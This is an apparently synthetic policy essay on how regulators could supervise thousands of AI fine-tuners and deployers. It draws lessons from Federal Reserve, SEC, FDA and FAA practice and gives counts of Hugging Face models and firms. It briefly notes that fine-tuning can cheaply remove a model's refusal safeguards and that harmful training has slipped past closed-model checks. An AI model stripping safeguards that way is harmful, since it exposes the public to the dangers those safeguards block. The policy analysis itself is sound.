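# Supervising Thousands of AI Developers: Lessons from Financial, Drug and Aviation Regulation

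## What supervision is and who would be supervised in AI

Governments that worry about a risky industry usually pass laws and also employ officials who read firms' internal papers, question their staff and tell them what to change. Banks, drug manufacturers and airlines are all supervised this way, and in recent years lawyers and policy researchers have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence. Most of these proposals focus on the handful of very large companies that train the most capable models. But thousands of other people and firms alter those models or build products on them, and some of the risk remains when they do. Financial, drug and aviation regulators have spent decades working out how to deal with large numbers of small firms. Their record is mixed, but it is the closest thing to evidence on how to supervise the rest of the AI industry.

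### Writing rules, supervising and punishing

People often confuse a regulator's three jobs, which are writing rules, supervision and enforcement. The examples of banking rules in *Supervising Large Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Hirtle and colleagues, 2016) cover who may own a bank, what a bank may do and what minimum requirements it must meet. Supervision is the continuing oversight of a firm by officials who can demand information, examine the firm and require changes. Enforcement is the punishment of a firm that has broken the law or refuses to correct its conduct.

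Supervision involves more than checking compliance. Bank supervisors also look for "unsafe or unsound practices", which may break no particular rule, and what they learn informs later rules, according to *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017), a study of the daily work of supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. When a supervisor at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, finds a serious problem, the first step is normally a confidential notice called a "matter requiring attention". The eight largest US banks had a total of 121 such notices outstanding at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*. Supervisors can escalate to cease-and-desist orders and fines.

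Each of those eight banks has its own dedicated team, which starts the year with a plan. A central committee approves the plans for all the banks together so that it can compare them. The team then spends much of its time on what supervisors call monitoring. They meet the bank's managers regularly and read internal reports that arrive daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly. Eisenbach and colleagues note that they often put the same question to several people, because answers that do not match can point to a problem.

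Examinations are the formal part of supervision, and a large bank goes through several a year. The examiners write down what they want to find out, send the bank a letter asking for documents, interview managers and test a sample of transactions. More senior supervisors, some of whom have seen the same issue at other banks, challenge the examiners' conclusions before the bank sees them. The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025), the internal handbook for this work, gives the team 60 days from the close of an examination to send the bank a letter with its conclusions. If the letter demands a fix, the bank's own auditors check the fix first, and then the supervisors check it again. According to the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle*, the bank gets three ratings at the end of the cycle (for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls), and the lead examiner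 presents them to the board of directors.

This work takes many people. In 2014 the New York Fed's teams for its largest firms averaged twelve staff, plus nine specialists in particular risks. Even so, supervisors fall behind. In July 2026 the central bank's inspector general looked at the next tier down, a group of 33 large and foreign banking organisations. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026) reports that, for most of the findings in its sample from reviews covering several banks at once, supervisors did not finish checking the fixes until several months after the banks submitted them.

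Supervision also takes judgment. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, paused some cybersecurity examinations of the largest banks. They wanted to give the banks time to deal with weaknesses that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026, *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*). Supervisors could do this without a new rule, a freedom that makes supervision attractive but also makes lawyers nervous.

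### The case for supervising AI developers

Peter Wills makes the fullest argument for bringing this model to AI in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. ("Frontier" developers are those building the most capable models.) In his account, supervision combines two powers. Officials can see non-public information without opening a formal investigation, and they have discretion over how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a product.

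His main reason for wanting supervision in AI is that nobody yet knows which detailed rules would be right. The technology changes fast enough to make specific rules obsolete, and many of the most serious risks are still speculative. A supervisor can learn first and tighten the rules later. Developers also know about new capabilities before the public does, and they use their own unreleased models internally, where no customer or journalist would notice a problem.

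A legislature would ban developers from some activity, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Laws usually measure this limit, called a compute threshold, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Supervisors would receive regular reports on safety measures and test results, ask for more information when concerned, and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might only spread good practice among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

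Wills warns that supervisors may become too deferential to an industry that pays far better than the government does. They may also act arbitrarily or leave firms guessing about how to comply, and the secrets they hold make them a target for hackers. His full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore argues that supervision is justified only where it could achieve its goal, no other kind of regulation can, and the goal matters more than the risks of official discretion. He thinks frontier developers meet these conditions, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but it is much less obvious that a six-person software company does.

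The scheme requires that there be only a few firms, and that officials can find them, read useful records and interview staff. Michael Bennett, who builds on Wills's work, argues that the cost of continuous supervision by dedicated teams is manageable only for a small number of firms. He estimates that three to six US companies are developing the most dangerous AI, and accepts that lighter tiers of supervision might become necessary if that number grew.

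Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) openly make the same assumption in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. They put the number of US firms producing frontier systems at five to ten. They propose regulating companies instead of particular models or uses, and their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They deliberately leave out small firms, to spare start-ups the paperwork and to focus the government's scarce technical expertise on the companies where they think it matters most.

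This seems a sound way to watch the frontier. But Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect that the most widely deployed systems will mainly be ones the frontier companies build and control themselves. In 2026 the US government showed what it can do when a company has that control. It imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to disable its newly released Fable 5 model, then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Lawfare recounts that informal negotiations later ended both restrictions. Ball complained in *What Should Be Done* that this amounted to a licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew. However badly it was run, it relied on having a company to contact and a service to switch off, and a good part of the AI industry has neither.

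### How a model reaches its users

An AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's output is good. The organisation that trains the model is the upstream developer. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

The upstream developer can then either keep the file on its own servers and sell access, so that customers send in text and get text back, or publish the file. An open-weight model has public trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and change it. Most people get such files from a model host, a website like Hugging Face that stores and distributes models.

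A fine-tuner is a person or firm that trains someone else's model further to change its behaviour or abilities. This usually means a much smaller set of examples than the original training used, and it typically costs less than 1% as much, according to research that Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) cite in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. A deployer is a person or firm that puts a model to use in a product, a service or its own operations, whether or not it changes the model. One firm can easily be both. (Williams and colleagues speak of "downstream developers", a group that takes in fine-tuners and also people who modify a model in other ways, for instance by writing software that lets it act as an autonomous agent. It leaves out deployers who use a model exactly as it comes.)

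Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards because they are stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned. A developer may train its model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, and further training can cheaply undo that while leaving the model about as capable as before. Williams and colleagues also point to research in which fine-tuning on harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards. Customers can fine-tune some closed models too, through the developer's service, and researchers have got harmful training through its checks, though the developer can at least close the account. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of a modified model causing concrete harm, and they suggest that one reason may be that harm is hard to trace back to a modification.

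Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them. A drug company that finds a bad batch can trace which wholesalers received it and ask for the pills back. But anyone who downloads model weights can run them on their own machine without contacting the publisher, and each copy works as well as the original. Removing the file from a host stops new downloads there, but people who already have copies can keep using them and post them elsewhere. An improved version replaces the old one only for people who choose to switch. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and influential proposal for rules on powerful models, lists the difficulty of stopping capabilities from spreading among the basic problems regulators would face.

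### A small firm and its clinics

Suppose a company of six people wants to sell a writing assistant to medical clinics. It downloads an open-weight model from a host, rents computing power for a few days and fine-tunes the model on consultation notes and treatment guidelines. The fine-tuned model writes much better clinical notes than the original. The company builds it into an app, and forty clinics subscribe. The company is both a fine-tuner and a deployer. The clinics are also deployers, and the doctors are the users. Williams and colleagues list a real medical model, Meditron, among their examples of downstream development.

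Suppose the fine-tuning has also made the model less cautious, so it sometimes leaves out a warning about two drugs that interact badly. The upstream developer does not know that the company exists. The host may have a record of a download. The clinics see the notes but have no practical way to examine the model, and a missing warning is hard to notice. The six people at the company are best placed to catch the fault, since they have the weights and know what they changed. But they did not see the original training, and they may not have thought to test for this fault.

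Neither the supervisor that Wills proposes nor the one that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would cover this company. It spends far less than $1 billion, and its few days of training fall far below any threshold aimed at frontier models. A supervisor could examine the upstream developer thoroughly, find everything in order and still miss the problem, which arose only after the model file had left that developer. If the company had rented access to a closed model instead, the upstream developer could at least have changed the model for every customer at once or cut this company off, but it still might not have known what information doctors were getting from the app.

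Ball and Ramakrishnan write that safety is often best understood as a property of the systems and processes around a model. They use this to argue for regulating big companies as a whole, but it applies just as well to the six people and their app.

### Three older fields

Financial regulators supervise firms continuously because a safe bank or broker can quickly become unsafe. The Federal Reserve supervises 3,316 small banking organisations alongside the eight giants. In the securities business, a private body called FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Bank supervisors already reach some AI deployers. They now raise AI in every routine examination, although Tolomia (2026) reports that so far they are mostly gathering facts.

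Drug and medical device regulation starts from the product. A manufacturer must usually get the regulator's approval for a particular drug before selling it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this suits products that do not become riskier after they ship. Their argument is slightly too simple, because careless manufacturing can spoil a good drug, so regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration also inspect factories. Drug and device regulators have long experience with firms that copy or alter products developed by others.

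Aviation regulators approve aircraft designs and license the pilots, airlines and repair shops that operate and maintain the aircraft. Companies other than the manufacturer also modify aircraft long after delivery, which is about as close as any older industry comes to fine-tuning. The US Federal Aviation Administration leaves part of the checking to designees, who are private people or firms authorised to make findings on its behalf.

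None of these regulators could supervise every firm as closely as the Federal Reserve supervises its largest banks. At the New York Fed's 2014 ratio of about twenty staff per firm, a thousand fine-tuners would need about twenty thousand supervisors. The New York Fed's entire supervision group had about 675 people that year. No one proposes staffing at that level, but a supervisor that cannot examine most firms still has to decide which ones to examine, whose assessments of the others to rely on, and what to do about firms it may never have heard of, like the one with the forty clinics.

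## How many AI developers and deployers there are

A supervisor of AI could have about ten firms to watch or more than a million, depending on what it counts. Most published figures count model files on a website, which is a poor guide to the number of companies because one developer may upload the same model in a dozen formats, and many uploaders are students or hobbyists. A supervisor needs to know the number of legal entities, meaning companies or people who can hold a licence or pay a fine. Nobody publishes that number, so any figure has to be a rough estimate that starts from the file counts.

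### Three million repositories

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes Hugging Face as the main global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. Each model has a repository, a public folder that holds the weights and usually some documentation. theCUBE Research reports that the number of public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026. It had passed 3 million by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the company's autumn survey. In September, AI agents created about one in seven of the site's new repositories, so the count partly reflects software acting with little human involvement.

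A large share of these models are derivatives, made by altering an existing model. The most popular starting point is Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen had 151,448 derivatives on the site by August and was gaining 180 to 210 a day, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research. By the end of November it had more than 170,000. Alibaba claims over 300,000. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* points out that this is about twice what Hugging Face recorded. Some of the difference may be models on other sites, since Alibaba runs its own distribution platform.

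Derivatives vary a lot in how much work they take to make. Hugging Face has a breakdown from a slightly earlier date, when Qwen had 134,553 derivatives. Of these, 94,320 were adapters, small files of extra parameters that are added to the original model to change its behaviour. Another 28,908 were fine-tuned versions of the whole model, and 9,564 were quantised copies, which are compressed to run on cheaper hardware. So about nine in ten involved new training, though training an adapter can take just an evening. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, had 38,823 derivatives, 97% of them adapters.

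*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps how models on Hugging Face descend from one another, using a snapshot of all 1.86 million models then on the site. Uploaders can add a tag that names the model they started from, and the researchers used these tags to draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen are its direct children, of which thirteen are quantised copies and five are fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes have children of their own.

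A fine-tuner may therefore be working on a model that several strangers have already changed, and may have got it from an account as small as its own. The trees also depend on what uploaders choose to declare. If a fine-tuner leaves out the tag, the resulting model looks like an original.

Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had a model card, the standard document describing what a model is for and what its risks are. The median card was 238 words long, and the shortest was eleven characters. Cards tend to be shorter for models further down a family tree, where each model is adapted from an earlier one, and to contain more template and automatically generated text. Licences also change down the tree, usually becoming more permissive and sometimes departing from the original model's terms. This is discouraging for any scheme that relies on safety information or legal duties passing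 from one developer to the next.

### Which of these models anyone uses

Most of the three million have hardly any users. theCUBE Research reports that, in Hugging Face's August figures, about 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories (about 44,000) accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

Downloads are a poor guide to risk, so a supervisor could not simply watch those 44,000 and ignore the rest. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives more of the August data. One small model that helps software compare pieces of text had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. No model released in 2026 made the top 25, and thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022. Among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters accounted for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with over 100 billion for 1%. A supervisor that worked down the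 download ranking would spend years on old, weak models that run inside other software.

The ranking also misses firms that matter. The six-person company with the forty clinics has no reason to publish its fine-tuned model. Even if it did, it would need only one download to serve every clinic. As TNW notes, Hugging Face's download figures leave out private deployments and access through a developer's paid service. These probably account for much of the commercial activity.

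### From repositories to developers

Hugging Face (2026) reported having 13 million users in 2025, but presumably most of them only download files. Curated lists are more useful. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, focuses on about 1,500 "mainline" models that the rest of the ecosystem builds on. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models that its editors consider important, listed 817 models from 270 organisations in September 2026. So there are about a thousand open models worth a specialist's attention, and they come from a few hundred organisations.

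There is no similar index of fine-tuners. The organisations in the Artifacts Hub have about three models each, and if the same ratio held for the 44,000 repositories with most of the downloads, about 15,000 developers would have published them. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models in the first seven months of 2026, which makes the number of developers lower, while hobbyists who publish a single model make it higher. Many of the 15,000 would be individuals or would live outside any one supervisor's jurisdiction. A supervisor would often not know which developers these were, because opening an account takes only an email address.

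### Counting by training compute

Lawmakers who want a shorter list usually count by training compute. *Data on AI Models*, from the research group Epoch AI, treats a model as large-scale if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). By Epoch AI's count, only two models had passed that threshold in 2020, and developers released more than 40 such models in 2023. An early version of the group's database listed over 180, and the most advanced models now use far more compute than the threshold.

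Even a threshold as low as 10^23 FLOP would miss most fine-tuners, unless the law also counted the compute used to train the original model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of that compute, so fine-tuning a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would use less than 10^23 FLOP.

By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

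These counts are partly guesswork. When a developer does not publish a model's size or the amount of training data, Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores. Image and video generators have no standard benchmarks, so it uses user preferences and the developer's resources instead. Developers are not becoming more forthcoming, and about half of the leading open models on Hugging Face come with no information about their training hardware, according to 凤凰网. A supervisor without the power to demand records could not be sure which developers were over a compute threshold.

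### Kumar and Manning's forecast

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how much these lists will grow by the end of 2028. It estimates how much computing power there will be and then how many models of each size that computing power could train, rather than extrapolating the number of models directly.

Kumar and Manning began with the total compute available for AI. In Epoch AI's data, training compute grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. A separate analysis of chip supply gave growth of 3.4-fold a year in compute for all AI work, due to more chips, better chips and a rising share of chips going to AI. Kumar and Manning weighted the second figure three times as heavily as the first, which yields about 4.1-fold a year. They admit the weighting is subjective.

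The forecast assigns 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models for customers and to research experiments.

The forecast then divides the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023 the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models within a factor of ten of that size used 90% of the year's training compute, models ten to a hundred times smaller used 8.6%, and models a hundred to a thousand times smaller used about 1%. The split was similar in earlier years. Each size band gets roughly ten times as much compute as the band below it, but each of its models also uses about ten times as much, so the number of models in each band is about the same. The forecast uses ratios between about 8 and 12.6 for the compute in adjacent bands.

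The last input is the size of the largest model, because the bands are defined relative to it. Historically, excluding one outlier, the largest training run used about 10% to 50% of a year's training compute. GPT-3, for example, used 46% in 2020. Kumar and Manning extended the range down to 5%, expecting more companies to train at the largest scale, which would lower the share of any single run. They then ran the calculation many times with different values to get a range of outcomes.

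An April 2025 forecast estimates that by the end of 2028 there will be 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (median 165) and 45 to 148 trained with more than 10^26 (median 81). The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. At the time of the forecast, about 30 models were above the lower threshold and 2 were above the higher one. In the forecast, each year adds more models than the year before, so a supervisor that hires only enough staff for today's models will soon be short of people.

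It is too early to say whether the forecast is right, because the count of 33 from mid-2025 is barely above its starting point. Epoch AI's projection is a slightly better check. If the number of models above 10^26 grows at a constant rate from 30 at the start of 2027 to 200 at the start of 2030, it will be a little over 100 at the end of 2028, which is above Kumar and Manning's median of 81 but well inside their range. The two agree less well on the near term. Constant growth from two models in April 2025 to 81 at the end of 2028 would give only about 11 at the end of 2026, against Epoch AI's 30. The forecast may be somewhat low, which would fit with a bias that Kumar and Manning point out, since Epoch AI's database covers only notable models and so misses some, especially smaller ones.

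The forecast counts models worldwide, so it includes some that neither the EU nor the US would regulate, such as those offered only in China. It also leaves out companies that modify someone else's large model, although some rules may cover them.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. This would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35 and no upward trend. The count doesn't grow with total compute because it depends on how that compute is divided among models. If the largest model takes a fifth of the year's training compute, and the average covered model is a third of its size, then the average covered model takes a fifteenth of the total. If covered models together take 90%, there are 13 or 14 of them. Quadrupling everybody's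 compute makes each model four times bigger but leaves the number unchanged. The count rises only if more companies compete at the top, so that the largest run takes a smaller share.

That would suit a supervisor with a fixed number of staff. But a model that drops off the list because bigger ones have appeared is as capable as before, and people may still be fine-tuning it.

### Deployers

Counts of models are a poor guide to the number of deployers, who may never train or upload anything, so the best source is official business surveys. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU enterprises with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The EU has about 1.5 million such enterprises, so about 300,000 of them were deployers. In the United States, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey found that about 18% of firms used AI by the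 end of 2025. The country has about six million employers, so about a million of them were deployers.

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. The Census Bureau used to ask whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, and only about 10% said yes. The figure rose sharply when the bureau began asking about any business function. Both surveys are now a year old, and the true numbers are probably higher.

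Most of these 1.3 million firms matter little to a safety supervisor, since even an estate agent who drafts adverts with a chatbot counts as a deployer. The important ones sell AI products for sensitive purposes or let AI influence decisions that could seriously hurt someone. If only one in a hundred did so, there would still be 13,000 of them in the EU and the United States. That share is only an illustration, but the true share would have to be tiny for the total to be close to the five to ten firms that most proposals are designed for.

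The table shows what different definitions would mean for a supervisor. The firm counts are rough estimates, except for the 270 organisations. The 10^25 FLOP row assumes constant growth up to Kumar and Manning's median and, again, about three models per developer.

| Definition | Who it covers | Models | Firms or people | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Developers within a factor of ten of the largest training run | 14–16 new ones a year | 5–15 | Kumar and Manning |
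| Narrow, with a fixed line | Developers of any model above 10^25 FLOP | About 65 at the end of 2026 | About 20 | Kumar and Manning |
| Middle | Developers of the most important open-weight models | 817 | 270 | Interconnects |
| Middle, with fine-tuners | Developers of public models with substantial downloads | About 44,000 | 5,000–45,000 | theCUBE Research |
| Middle, deployers only | Firms using AI where it could do serious harm, at one in a hundred | Unknown | About 13,000 in the EU and US | Eurostat and US Census Bureau |
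| Wide | Everyone who publishes a model, and every business that uses one | Over 3 million | Over 1.3 million | 凤凰网, Eurostat and US Census Bureau |

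## How many firms a supervisor can examine and how it chooses them

The share of firms a supervisor can examine in a year is the number of examiners multiplied by the number of examinations each completes, divided by the number of firms. If 100 examiners complete four examinations each, they cover 400 firms a year. If the supervisor oversees 5,000 firms, they examine 8% of them each year and need twelve and a half years to examine every firm once.

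An estimate of 5,000 AI developers is optimistic. If 15,000 have public models with substantial downloads, the same examiners would reach each one about once in 37 years. A twelve-year gap might be tolerable for a firm whose business barely changes, but a fine-tuner may replace its model several times a year, so even a recent examination may have covered a model that is no longer in use.

### What a rare examination deters

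Most firms will never see an examiner in a given year, so supervision depends partly on their worrying that they might. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard reasoning in 1968. A firm that cares only about money will comply if

c × d × F > G

where c is the chance of an examination, d is the chance that an examination finds the breach, F is the penalty and G is what the firm gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a firm saves $50,000 a year by skipping safety tests, coverage is 8%, and examiners would spot the missing tests half the time. The firm's chance of getting caught in any year is 4%, so the penalty must exceed $1.25 million, or 25 times the gain.

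A large bank can pay a $1.25 million fine, but a six-person software company probably can't, and a bigger fine makes no difference to a firm that would go bankrupt either way. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. He wrote about firms that take too little care because they can't pay for all the harm they cause, but the same limit applies to fines.

If the company in the example has only $300,000, a fine can't take more than that. Coverage would then have to exceed 33% to deter it, which means examining each firm every three years and employing more than 400 examiners for 5,000 firms. If examiners found every breach, 17% coverage and about 210 examiners would be enough. So a supervisor of small firms can't make up for rare examinations with large fines, as it might with large firms. It needs more or better examinations, or non-financial penalties such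 as banning the owners from the industry.

The formula fits deliberate corner-cutting best. The six people selling a writing assistant to clinics don't know that it omits a drug warning, and they gain nothing from the omission. The threat of a penalty won't help them find the fault, but an examiner who has seen it elsewhere might. Many breaches by small firms are probably like this, so examinations are useful as advice even where they are too rare to deter anyone.

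### Investment advisers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examines investment advisers, firms that manage other people's money or advise on it. It examined 14% to 16% of them each fiscal year from 2020 to 2024 and 13% in 2025, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The SEC Published Its Priorities. The Budget Published the Odds* (2026), citing the agency's latest budget request. The SEC estimates that it examined 9% in fiscal 2026, which ended in September, and expects to examine 11% in 2027. A year earlier, its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) had forecast 11% for 2026. There are about 16,300 advisers, so 9% is roughly 1,500 examinations a year, or one per adviser every eleven years.

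Staff cuts explain only part of the fall in coverage. The examinations division shrank from 1,066 full-time posts in 2025 to 942 in 2026, a drop of 12%. If the remaining staff had kept up the old pace, coverage would have fallen only to between 11% and 12%. As Bureaucracy Times points out, the budget request doesn't explain the drop in coverage, or why coverage should recover in 2027, when the agency has asked for just ten more posts.

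The loss of experienced staff may explain some of it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) that 14% of the SEC's examinations staff left in fiscal 2025. GAO interviewed 61 employees from across the SEC, and 33 said that departing colleagues had unique knowledge or specialist expertise. The interviewees were not a representative sample, but their account is plausible, and a new examiner may need years to become as quick as the one who left.

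Coverage also depends on what an agency counts as an examination. The SEC's percentage includes limited reviews and visits prompted by a tip. In *SEC Enforcement Trends for Investment Advisers*, Morgan Lewis lawyers Boujoukos, Gibson and colleagues (2026) expect more examinations by correspondence, in which staff analyse a firm's data on a specific issue without visiting. They note that these examinations count the same as full on-site ones, and they expect fewer of them to lead to enforcement. An agency could thus report higher coverage while finding less at each firm. In Becker's formula, c would rise and d would fall, and a firm might have no more reason to comply than before.

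Brokers are much more likely to be examined than advisers. Examiners reached 53% of brokers in fiscal 2025, and the SEC estimates 45% for 2026 and 2027. But these figures include examinations by FINRA and other self-regulatory organisations, and Bureaucracy Times notes that the SEC's own share can't be separated. Advisers have no such organisation, so the SEC examines them without that help.

### Drug and device plants

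The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects drug and medical device plants to check that they follow good manufacturing practice. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* lists 13,711 drug plants and 29,178 device plants for fiscal 2025. The agency carried out 3,732 inspections at these plants, or about nine for every hundred plants. The report gives the plants' locations but doesn't separate drug from device inspections.

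| Location | Registered drug and device plants | Inspections, fiscal 2025 | Inspections per 100 plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,417 | 217 | 15.3 |
| United States | 22,223 | 2,740 | 12.3 |
| United Kingdom | 793 | 51 | 6.4 |
| European Union | 4,830 | 227 | 4.7 |
| Rest of the world | 7,073 | 279 | 3.9 |
| China | 6,553 | 218 | 3.3 |

These rates are a little too low, because the count leaves out pre-approval inspections and inspections of companies that make the simplest devices. The FDA also relied on 393 inspections by foreign regulators, mostly European. Even so, the gap between India and China is large. India may have a larger share of drug plants, which would justify more visits, but the published figures don't show whether it does.

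The inspection rate for drug plants alone is higher than the combined rate. In a November 2024 report, the GAO counted 621 foreign and 444 domestic drug inspections in fiscal 2023, 36% fewer than in 2019. A legal commentary on Mondaq puts the number of drug manufacturing plants at just over 4,700, which would make coverage about 23%. The commentary also gives higher inspection totals, 906 domestic and 768 foreign, which would raise coverage to 36%. The two sets of figures probably include different kinds of inspection. The coverage rate also depends on which firms are counted, since the larger official count of 13,711 includes blood banks and makers of medical gases and medicated animal feed.

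The FDA has struggled to keep investigators. It hired 105 between 2022 and 2024 and lost about as many, which left it with around 230, according to MPR News' *FDA layoffs could compromise safety of medications made at foreign factories* (2025). About a third lacked the experience to inspect a foreign plant independently. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports that vacancies rose from 25 in November 2021 to 73 in 2023. Investigators leave partly because they can spend up to 75% of their time travelling, and the GAO also lists pay, training and workload among the reasons.

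With 230 investigators and 1,065 inspections a year, each investigator averages between four and five. Assuming four examinations a year per examiner is therefore realistic, at least for work that involves visiting a site and reading its records.

According to the FDA's report, the agency spent about $221 million of its general funding on the 3,732 inspections, or $59,000 each. The average was about $52,000 in the United States and $78,000 abroad. These figures exclude spending from industry fees and the cost of any later enforcement. If examining a fine-tuner cost the same, examining 8% of 15,000 developers each year would cost about $71 million, and examining all of them would cost almost $900 million. Examining a six-person company should cost less than inspecting a drug factory, but the examiners would need skills that command higher salaries.

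### Aircraft operators

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assigns named inspectors to each airline, charter operator and repair shop it certifies, and they plan a programme of checks for each one. Nearly every firm therefore has someone watching it, but a shortage of inspectors limits how closely they can watch. The FAA has several thousand inspectors for several thousand such firms, but a large airline needs a whole team, and inspectors also have to deal with flight schools, pilots and mechanics, so one inspector may be responsible for many small repair shops.

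An inspector assigned to a firm gets to know it well, but that familiarity can also weaken supervision. In 2007, an FAA supervisor let Southwest Airlines keep flying 46 aircraft that had missed mandatory checks for fuselage cracks, even though the airline was getting plenty of attention from officials at the time.

If an AI supervisor copied this arrangement with 100 examiners and 15,000 developers, each examiner would cover 150 firms and could spend about a day and a half a year on each. That is enough time to answer questions and read a short report, but hardly enough to test a model.

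### Ranking firms by risk

When a supervisor can examine only 8% of firms, its choice of firms matters a great deal. The SEC's examiners consider a firm's examination history, tips, the time since it registered and news reports. For fiscal 2027, they have also singled out advisers that are newly registered, have merged, have changed their business model or have taken on new types of client (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*). These choices are sensible because a firm that has just changed what it does has probably not yet updated its controls. A supervisor of fine-tuners could also look for firms that have recently changed what they do.

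The FDA has a more formal method. Federal law requires it to schedule inspections by risk, taking into account the danger inherent in the product, the plant's history of recalls, and how often inspectors have visited and what they found. The agency's drug centre combines these and other factors in what it calls the site selection model. Each plant gets points for, among other things:

- the type of plant and the type of product, with more points for sterile injections than for ordinary tablets
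- the number of patients who take its products
- recalls, complaints and reports of defects
- problems at earlier inspections, including those by trusted foreign regulators
- the time since the last inspection, with special treatment for plants that no inspector has visited

The model weights the factors, adds them up and ranks the plants. Inspectors work from the top of the list. A plant that makes low-risk tablets and has a clean record can go many years without an inspection, but its score rises as time passes.

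The ranking is only as accurate as its inputs, and some of those depend on plants being honest. A plant that hides its failures has few recalls and looks safe. Inspections don't always correct this, because the FDA has usually told foreign plants in advance that inspectors are coming. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) attributes this practice to travel logistics, access and visas. A plant with several weeks' notice can tidy up, which lowers d. The model also can't rank a plant that has failed to register.

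Even a good ranking doesn't help if inspectors never reach the plants near the top. The pandemic left a backlog of foreign plants that the FDA had never inspected or had not inspected for five years, according to a summary of GAO testimony by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In 2023, contaminated eye drops from a factory in India caused an outbreak in the United States that infected about 80 people and killed four of them. The FDA had not inspected the factory before the outbreak, even though the factory was making a sterile product.

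Ranking also shifts examinations from small firms to large ones. Boujoukos and colleagues expect large advisers always to rank high because they hold more money for more clients. Suppose the supervisor with 400 examinations a year uses half of them to examine each of the 200 largest firms once. The remaining 4,800 firms share the other 200, so about 4% of them are examined each year and the average wait is 24 years. The penalty needed to deter them rises from $1.25 million to $2.4 million, and they are the firms least able to pay it. Favoring large firms may still be the right choice if they can do much more damage. That is less clear for AI, because a very small firm can publish a model with its safeguards removed for anyone to download.

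In its first years, an AI supervisor would have little information for ranking firms, because it would have no register of them, no record of recalls and no earlier examinations. Download counts are a poor substitute because they mostly reflect old and weak models. The supervisor would do better to consider what a model can do, whether the fine-tuner removed safeguards, what the product is for and how many people depend on it, but it would have to collect most of this information itself.

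### Why some examinations should be random

A supervisor that examines only the firms it already suspects learns little about the rest. If it finds breaches at 60% of the firms it visits, breaches could be common across the industry, or the supervisor could be good at ranking firms by risk. Its findings also tend to confirm its suspicions, because examiners visit the kinds of firm where they found problems before, find more there, and use the results to rank firms for future visits. Meanwhile, a new kind of problem can go unnoticed at other firms.

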